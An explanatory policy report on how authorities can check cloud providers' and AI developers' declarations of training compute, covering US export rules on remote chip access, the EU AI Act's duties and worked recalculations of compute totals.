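# Checking what cloud providers declare about AI compute use

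## What a compute declaration is and how it can be false

A compute declaration is a statement to a public authority about who used computing power for AI, how much they used, and for what kind of work. Developers, the firms that train AI models, declare their largest training runs. Cloud providers, the firms that rent out AI chips or run them for a developer, make declarations about their customers and the installations they operate. (The EU AI Act instead uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model.) An authority that regulates AI by the amount of computing behind it must at first rely mostly on these declarations, because the work happens inside private companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that oversight often depends on what those companies report about themselves, and that they have growing incentives to distort their reports.

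### Compute and its units

In this field, compute means the number of calculations performed. To train a model, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs fit the training data. Every adjustment takes multiplications and additions. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or addition on numbers that can have a fractional part.

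A total in FLOP is different from a speed in FLOP per second, though the two look similar in writing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, extra duties begin for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 53,000 times that weekly total.

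No training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. Chips wait for data from one another, slow down when they overheat, and break. A task's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves. The H100, the A100's successor, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At full speed, 1,300 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days; at 34% utilisation, a figure that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their estimates, about 3,800 would be needed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that such losses can't be calculated from a chip's data sheet, because they vary over time and can only be measured on the running machines. (They are at a Shanghai company developing its own metering system, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the point seems sound.) So even if a firm declares every chip truthfully, the compute it got from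 them may be uncertain by a factor of two or three.

Export law needs a measure of the chip itself, regardless of how it is used. The US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 on 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100 is roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the US export category for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, as a proof of concept for international rules, without endorsing its exact limits.

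### Clusters, and what they do

AI chips, also called accelerators or GPUs, sit several to a server. Fast network links join the servers into a cluster, where thousands of chips can work on one task. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. Building one is expensive, so many developers rent remote access to chips and pay by the number of chips and hours. Others buy their own chips. Meta, for example, publicly announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, uses this announcement to show how much an authority can learn from public statements alone. Heim and colleagues also count a company that supplies chips only to itself as a cloud provider. Otherwise it could escape every duty by calling its use internal.

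The same cluster can do very different kinds of work. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Developers then usually refine the model on a smaller amount of data, which is called fine-tuning. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes little compute for each answer but a great deal in total when millions of people are asking. A customer who rents a cluster to run a chatbot could switch part of it to training without renting anything more. An invoice for chip-hours therefore shows the most the customer could have computed, its compute budget, but not how much of that went to training, fine-tuning or inference.

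### Why regulators count compute

The case for counting compute starts with scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a fairly regular way as developers put more compute into training. Broader abilities tend to improve too. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, whereas a test of abilities needs a model to test. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the code or the data. Cost also rises in proportion to compute (a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10²⁵), so a compute threshold mostly spares small firms and universities.

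*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adopts the researcher Sara Hooker's standing objection to compute thresholds, that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms, or extra computation while a model is answering, can produce strong capabilities from less training. Heim and Koessler also call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they reply that a threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations should then decide which safeguards each model needs.

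Both the objection and the reply affect what a declaration should contain. If developers can substitute inference for training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues, a provider that declares only training runs leaves out compute that matters more each year. Lowering the threshold far enough to stop harmful uses of small models, however, would also disrupt ordinary business and academic work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute each requires and found that a single biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Compute declarations are thus useful for watching a small number of very large users, but they are little help against a fraudster with a few chips.

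### Developer, cloud provider, authority

Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s for three months. It may have to notify the authority that it is about to train a model above the reporting threshold and say how much compute it expects to use. It also tells the cloud provider who it is and, if asked, what it wants the chips for. The provider may have to tell the authority about the customer. It may also have to report where its own clusters are and how fast they can compute. Countries differ in how much of this they currently require by law. False statements can occur in what the developer tells the authority, what it tells the provider, and what the provider tells the authority.

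The law has long relied on some private firms as gatekeepers, which detect or refuse their customers' violations. Banks are the everyday example. No government office could follow every payment, but banks already process them, so the law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to do something similar for large AI work, and observe that far fewer firms have the chips for it than there are banks.

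A cloud provider already records how many chips each customer had and for how long, because it bills by those figures, and customers can hardly alter them. It also collects technical data, such as power draw and network traffic, to keep the machines working properly. It does not normally look at customers' code or data, and its contracts usually forbid it to. It can therefore report the size of a job and probably its type, but very little else.

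But the provider also has its own interests. It chooses its customers and earns money from them, and the authority knows the size of its clusters mainly because the provider has declared it. Where provider and developer are close partners or the same company, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both gain from fast progress. Their examples, from 2024, were Google, which builds data centres for its own models, OpenAI's ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon. Erben and colleagues likewise concede that cloud records are a weaker check on the developer in such cases. When one company fills both roles, its two declarations rely on the same company's records, so comparing them is not an independent check.

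A developer near a threshold gains by understating its compute use, while a firm that sells computing capacity may gain by overstating how much it has. Li and colleagues, who study a market in which many small operators rent out chips, worry about overstatement. They describe China's national capacity statistics as quarterly reports of theoretical peak performance, backed by random checks of electricity and traffic meters. This system covers the provider's own figures but not its customers.

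### Four kinds of false declaration

Erben and colleagues distinguish the risk that a developer understates a training run it declares from the risk that it never declares the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between declared and undeclared uses of compute. When developers rent compute from a cloud provider, a use can also be declared under the wrong label, or a customer under the wrong name. These four problems call for different checks, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

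The simplest false declaration understates the amount of compute. For example, a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model but declares 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. To check the declaration, a verifier can estimate the compute from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, estimate it again from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and see whether the two estimates agree with each other and with the declared amount.

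A company can declare a wrong figure without lying. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute behind a model, and that a developer could claim it had wasted much of the compute or spent it on other models. There is also disagreement about what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, while a recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The difference used to be trivial, commonly around 1% of the total, but Erben and colleagues estimate that later stages took roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. Two honest calculations could differ by that much, so recalculation is good for catching only large understatements.

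A declaration that misdescribes how compute was used may still give the correct total. For example, a developer might declare that its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP went into ten models of 2 × 10²⁴ each, or into answering users' questions, when it actually trained one large model. Recalculating the total would not reveal this. The provider has to compare the declared use with its technical records, because a single large training run has its own pattern of steady chip use and constant traffic between servers. This is called workload classification, and a customer who knows about it can try to disguise the pattern. A stricter check is to rerun samples of the declared work and see whether they give the expected results. An easier check is to ask whether the declared use fits the customer's line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes this among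 its checks on chip buyers, suggests that cloud providers could use it too, and rates its effectiveness as low.

A customer can also hide behind another name, such as that of a new company whose real owner is under sanctions. The declared amount and use may still be true. Providers can address this with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which they establish who the customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Much of what customers enter when they open an account is easy to fake, so a serious check has to use outside evidence such as corporate filings. For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced KYC checks as moderately effective, but warn that these checks screen a buyer before the sale and cannot monitor what happens afterwards. Rentals presumably have the same weakness, since an honest customer can later pass its login to someone else.

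Finally, someone may leave out a use or a whole cluster. If the authority knows about the data centre, inspectors add up all the declared uses and compare the total with what the provider's chips could have performed in that time. If the total is much lower, some chips were idle or doing undeclared work. This comparison depends on an accurate inventory of the chips, and inventories can be faked. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. According to the charges, one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the visit.

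The stocktaking misses any cluster the authority doesn't know about. To find such clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest using records of large chip sales, satellite images, energy data and protected channels for whistleblowers. A developer can also split one training run across several providers, so that each sees only a job below the threshold and correctly reports that it has nothing to declare. Checking any one provider more closely would not help, because none has made a false statement. Someone has to compare the providers' records to detect the full run.

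## What current rules make cloud providers declare

An authority that wants to compare providers' records needs a legal right to see them. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law requiring cloud providers to routinely report how much compute each customer used. The EU places duties on developers, while the United States places them mainly on companies that sell or hold export-controlled chips. The American rules are meant to keep China from using those chips, which is a narrower aim than tracking large training runs.

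### The American duties that lapsed

The United States came closer to a general system in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It also required any company that acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report the cluster's location and computing speed. A provider would have needed roughly 101,000 H100s in one cluster, at their 16-bit peak speed, to reach that threshold.

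The developer would have reported how much compute a training run used, and the provider would have reported its cluster's computing capacity. Neither report would have listed the cluster's customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both reporting duties.

The order had also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers with foreign customers, and the department published a proposal in January 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024). It covered American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power, storage or networks over the internet. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment. It would also have had to find out who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, and to verify these identities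 with documents or by other means. The provider would have had to record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the time of each connection, and keep its records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties. Providers would also have needed written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer they couldn't identify.

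A further section would have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large AI models. The text contained no figure for "large", and the department meant to publish the technical conditions later as interpretive rules.

The proposal's definition covered storage, networks and free trials as well as rented chips. A web-hosting firm would have had to identify a foreigner with a small website under the same rule as a foreigner renting 10,000 H100s, although procedures could vary with the provider's size and the risk. The proposal exempted every account whose customer and owners were all American, so cloud providers would have reported nothing about a wholly American developer's training runs, however large. The proposal also rested on an older executive order, number 13984, so the revocation in 2025 did not by itself end it, but the Department of Commerce had still not finalised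 it by March 2025.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The duties that did take effect come from export law. Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then climbed the list of importers of American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

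The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, tried to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its text, "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence, because an executive order changed the official term.

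The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, controls the supply of the chips. Anyone who exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the twenty-odd countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

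Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance. According to the National Law Review article, 758 H100s exceed the trigger, as do 334 of the newer B200s or five racks of 72 B200s each. A cluster of 758 H100s is less than a hundredth of the size of the cluster in the 2023 order. It is also less than half of what the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer receive in a year without a licence. The government never enforced that rule and has formally withdrawn it.

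Only the capacity that restricted companies can use counts towards the trigger. A data centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them (about 11.1 million TPP) to a Chinese firm without needing a licence under this section. The law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the operator must add together the capacity rented to unrelated Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. Two unrelated customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit if their capacity is added together, but not if each customer is counted separately.

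The trigger is also computing capacity, not the amount of computation done. The rule would treat renting 700 H100s for a week the same as renting them for two years, although the longer rental allows about a hundred times as much computation.

#### Linked data centres

The limit applies to the total for a customer's chips across an operator's "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so placing the chips in different buildings does not by itself keep an operator under the limit. If an operator has 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo working for the same Chinese company, and the two sites share workloads, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. Morrison Foerster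 suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

This provision works against splitting within one operator's network, but it does much less about a customer who rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated providers. Neither provider exceeds the limit, and their chips are counted together only if their facilities are linked. The customer might join the two sites with its own software, which could arguably make them linked, but neither provider could easily tell.

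#### Customers of customers

Access can be indirect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites the preamble, which extends the requirement to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model under contract for a company in Shanghai. The start-up's ownership papers would be in order, so the data centre would have to know what the start-up was doing and for whom. Katten therefore recommends that operators get statements from customers about their intended use, including any model training, and reserve the right to audit them.

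Such a statement is the closest thing in the rule to a declaration of the kind of work done. But the customer gives it to the provider, and the government sees it only if someone applies for a licence or the bureau asks for it.

### What the data centre has to answer

A company selling chips or servers to a foreign data centre is expected to obtain information about that data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to the bureau. The checks have to cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The stated reason is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight observe that this seems to extend the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control, so a Chinese shareholder with a small stake but a decisive vote might matter.

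If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has what export lawyers call a red flag. The law then presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. For example, a server maker with an order for 2,000 H100s from an operator in Japan asks who the operator's customers are and who owns them. The operator replies that its contracts forbid it to say. The server maker can look for other evidence that settles the question, apply for a licence, or give up the sale. If it ships anyway, it risks prosecution as though it had known of a prohibited use.

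That gives a data centre a strong reason to answer, since it needs chips, but gives no one a strong reason to be truthful. The operator wants the hardware, the supplier wants the sale, and plausible paperwork protects both. The supplier also loses its leverage once the last server arrives.

The rule makes data centre operators responsible for later changes in access. If an operator begins to give restricted companies more than the permitted access, the bureau treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient of this requirement. An honest operator will then watch its customer list,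 but if a dishonest one ignores the warning, the bureau would have to learn of the change from some other source.

#### Existing contracts and the 90 days

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date isn't enough. The bureau decides case by case.

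A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although 12 million TPP is the natural guess. More fundamentally, WilmerHale find that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Even so, an operator that ignores the deadline clearly risks being unable to buy more American chips. The bureau also lists possible measures against people and countries that help with evasion, including import restrictions and a place on the Entity List (the government's register of foreign parties who need a licence for American goods).

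#### The exception for recommendation systems

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. It applies only if the customer uses the computing access for nothing else, and a system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made.

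This is a real compute declaration, since it covers the customer, the quantity and the kind of work. It is easy to abuse, because the filing depends on what the customer says and the customer can later switch the chips to training. Katten also found a contradiction, because the preamble indicates that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence after all. They advise clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

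### Monthly reports, and data centres the rule leaves out

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the government sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. (Some short summaries give the impression that the American recipient files them.) According to a separate summary in the National Law Review (2026), each report is due on the first business day of the following month and must identify:

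- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any further end users
- the product, its export category, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction.

An official could add up these reports to get a fair estimate of the capacity that American cloud companies have installed in, say, Malaysia since November 2026. The reports would not cover chips delivered earlier, or show who rents the chips and for what. Malaysia may provide some further information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that the country's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use. The exemption covers only the country-based licence, so an American operator in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company still needs a licence under section 744.24.

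That section does not cover data centres in the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad. According to the interpretation in the National Law Review article, a Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new control. The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024 would have covered such a rental.

The licence conditions in a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, include a requirement that the recipient screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials will find it hard to check how a company in China does this.

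### The dispute over legal authority

The bureau used to tell companies that providing computational capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes this guidance and describes the new rule as a significant exception to it. The firm adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to control access through the cloud. Congress has not passed that bill, and the bureau based the new rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

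The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the rule as a control on goods. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a licence to send the same chips to the same companies. This defence seems fairly strong for new shipments, because export law has long allowed the government to refuse a sale based on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for an operator abroad that bought its chips lawfully, keeps them where they are and takes on a new customer. To call that a transfer, the bureau has to treat a change in who uses a machine remotely as though the machine had changed hands. A court might accept this interpretation, but a provider facing a penalty would have good reason to challenge it.

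A second dispute concerns past deployments. According to the rule's preamble, the older control on chips "for an entity" in China has always applied when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's total compute. The bureau advises companies that broke this requirement to come forward. But many of them had thought such rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster call the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

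The two tests can give opposite results. If a Chinese customer rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it uses 60% of the compute, so the older control applies, but its 4.7 million TPP is far below the new trigger. If a Chinese customer rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger one, it uses 10%, so the older control does not apply, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new trigger. A provider therefore needs to know both the share of a site's compute that each restricted customer uses and the total TPP that customer rents.

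The dispute affects how much an authority will learn, because operators who might have to admit to three years of violations have a reason to say little until a court or Congress settles it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own commitment to the rule is also uncertain. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale take this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

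### The European Union's duties on developers

The EU AI Act's duties depend on the model and fall on its developer. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and may pose a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission under Article 52. Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

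A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. When the developer knows this can shift the date by months. A developer with 3,800 H100s, for instance, might need about 90 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If it already knows when it commits the chips that the model will meet the threshold, it should notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision. If it claims to know only when the count passes 10²⁵, the Commission hears after about three months of training. Erben and colleagues propose the earlier date, when the developer commits resources to the main training run, and ask for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be.

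Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. It doesn't mention cloud invoices or usage logs. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could presumably include a rental contract. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself.

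The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also punish incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. A fine that large gives a developer a serious reason to report accurately, but only if it thinks the Commission could discover a false figure.

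All these duties fall on the developer, and the articles on general-purpose models do not require its cloud provider to confirm the figures. The Commission would normally have to ask the developer for the provider's records, so a developer under suspicion would choose what to hand over.

This gap is harder to close for data centres outside Europe. The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It does not cover a company in Texas that only rents out the chips, because that company places no model on the market. European legislators could get usage reports from a data centre in Frankfurt by amending the law and sending inspectors. For a data centre in Texas, they would need the provider's consent, leverage over its European business, or help from the American government, which has no general reporting duty of its own.

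American states have not filled the gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers. In 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill and to keep the records for the state's attorney general.

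### The rules compared

| Rule | Who declares | Threshold | Evidence required | Power to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers; owners of large clusters | Training run above 10²⁶ operations; cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Reports on training; location and computing power of clusters | None since revocation |
| Customer-identification rule (proposed January 2024; not final in March 2025) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer's account; figure for large training runs left to later rules | Identity, owners of 25% or more, payment, internet addresses | Compliance assessments, had the rule taken effect |
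| Section 744.24 (November 2026) | Chip suppliers; data centres outside the US | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies | Data centre's customer checks, including ownership and control | Licence decisions; demands for suppliers' records; presumed knowledge if a data centre will not answer |
| Older control on chips "for an entity", as the bureau now reads it | Chip suppliers; past violators through self-disclosure | Restricted company uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute | Customer's share of total compute | Enforcement under export law, on a contested reading |
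| Monthly reports, section 743.10 (November 2026) | Suppliers of exempt US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Any shipment that relies on the exemption | Parties, parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date | Exemption depends on the reports |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 and 91–92 | Developers | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties | Notification; documentation of compute, training time and energy | Information requests, model evaluations, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

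## Recalculating the compute behind a declared training run

The European Commission can demand enough documents from a developer to do a first check on a declared compute total. The check compares an estimate based on the chips with one based on the model. Erben and colleagues want developers to submit both estimates with their inputs, so that an official can redo the arithmetic.

### The two formulas

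The hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × duration in seconds × utilisation

The estimate from the model, in the form used for language models, needs only two numbers and a constant:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count by mistake would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 15 times too high.

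The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter and one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the correction to the parameter. If a developer freezes some parameters so that training leaves them unchanged, the last two operations aren't needed, and those parameters require only four per token.

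The two estimates require different confidential information. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and outsiders can sometimes find out. Companies may keep their utilisation confidential, but Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive than the details of the model. A rival could use parameter and token counts to estimate what the model costs to run and how much data the developer has collected. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation. Its weakness is that it counts everything the chips did, whatever the purpose.

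### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer, but only about 5% of the training used very long texts, so the detailed result is 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 6 or 7% more.

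For the hardware estimate, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports up to 16,384 H100s, each achieving 380 to 430 trillion operations per second depending on the stage of training. At 400 trillion, the full cluster would need 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours, to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Restarts and pauses would add more chip-hours. If the invoice showed 30 million, the hardware estimate would be 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14% above 3.8 × 10²⁵, and a verifier would have no reason to object. An invoice for 60 million would leave more than half of the chip time unexplained.

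This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the model. They multiply 6 by the active parameters and by the tokens processed per second, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. If the verifier puts that percentage into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens again, so the comparison checks only the developer's arithmetic.

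To make a separate estimate, the verifier has to choose the utilisation independently. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for language models. For 30 million H100-hours, the estimate could therefore be anywhere from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How many chips a large run needs

The same uncertainty affects estimates made before a run starts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the revoked American order, would need about 38,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so at that utilisation it performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 chips for what appear to be the same assumptions, but they don't show their calculation. Their number would be right if utilisation were about 22%, or if the chip's peak were about 630 trillion operations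 per second.

A utilisation of 22% is plausible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, reports 21% during steady training and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a higher figure, 56%, for small models trained on 128 H100s. It also reports 70% for the same runs, measured against the highest speed the chip can reach in practice instead of its data-sheet speed. A verifier who multiplied the 70% by the data-sheet speed would overstate the compute by a quarter.

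| Basis for the estimate | Operations per second per H100 | H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, implied by the figure from Heim and colleagues | 214 trillion | 60,000 |
| 34%, as they state | 336 trillion | 38,000 |
| 38%, lower figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 380 trillion | 34,000 |
| 43%, higher figure in the same paper | 430 trillion | 30,000 |
| 56%, from *Deep Ignorance* | 558 trillion | 23,000 |

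A small run may not be a good guide to a cluster of 20,000 chips, so the last row is probably optimistic. But if a provider looked only at customers with at least 60,000 H100s, it would miss a customer with 40,000 that could finish the run in three months.

### How much disagreement to tolerate

Erben and colleagues compared the two calculations for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Some of the difference arises without any misreporting, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵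 FLOP for a run declared at 10²⁵.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided that the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The guidelines also exclude repeated calculations from the count.

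Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on its parameters and tokens. A hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be within a factor of two of that, and the authority couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth. The chip-hours set a firm ceiling, since no chip runs faster than its peak. But if the hardware estimate assumes 40% utilisation, the ceiling is 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold of 10²⁵. Even if the hardware estimate had matched the declared figure, the ceiling would be 1.5 × 10²⁵, too high to rule out a run above the threshold. Allowing for a factor of two, the authority can be reasonably confident that a run stayed below the threshold only if the developer declares less than about 5 × 10²⁴.

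Erben and colleagues would settle such cases by convention, using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). For 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ that is 8.5 × 10²⁴, so the model stays below the threshold. Their annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. With estimates of 7.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.44 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean puts the model over the threshold and the harmonic mean puts it under. Any average also gives a developer a reason to understate whichever figure is harder to check.

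Under one test, a gap of more than ten times between declared and recalculated compute counts as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is far too loose to catch the most likely lie, which is declaring a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 8 × 10²⁴, a gap of only 2.5 times. Yet it may also be too strict for some honest developers. The European Commission's guidelines list an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, for which the hardware formula at 50% utilisation gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, a model that small would have needed 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the list.

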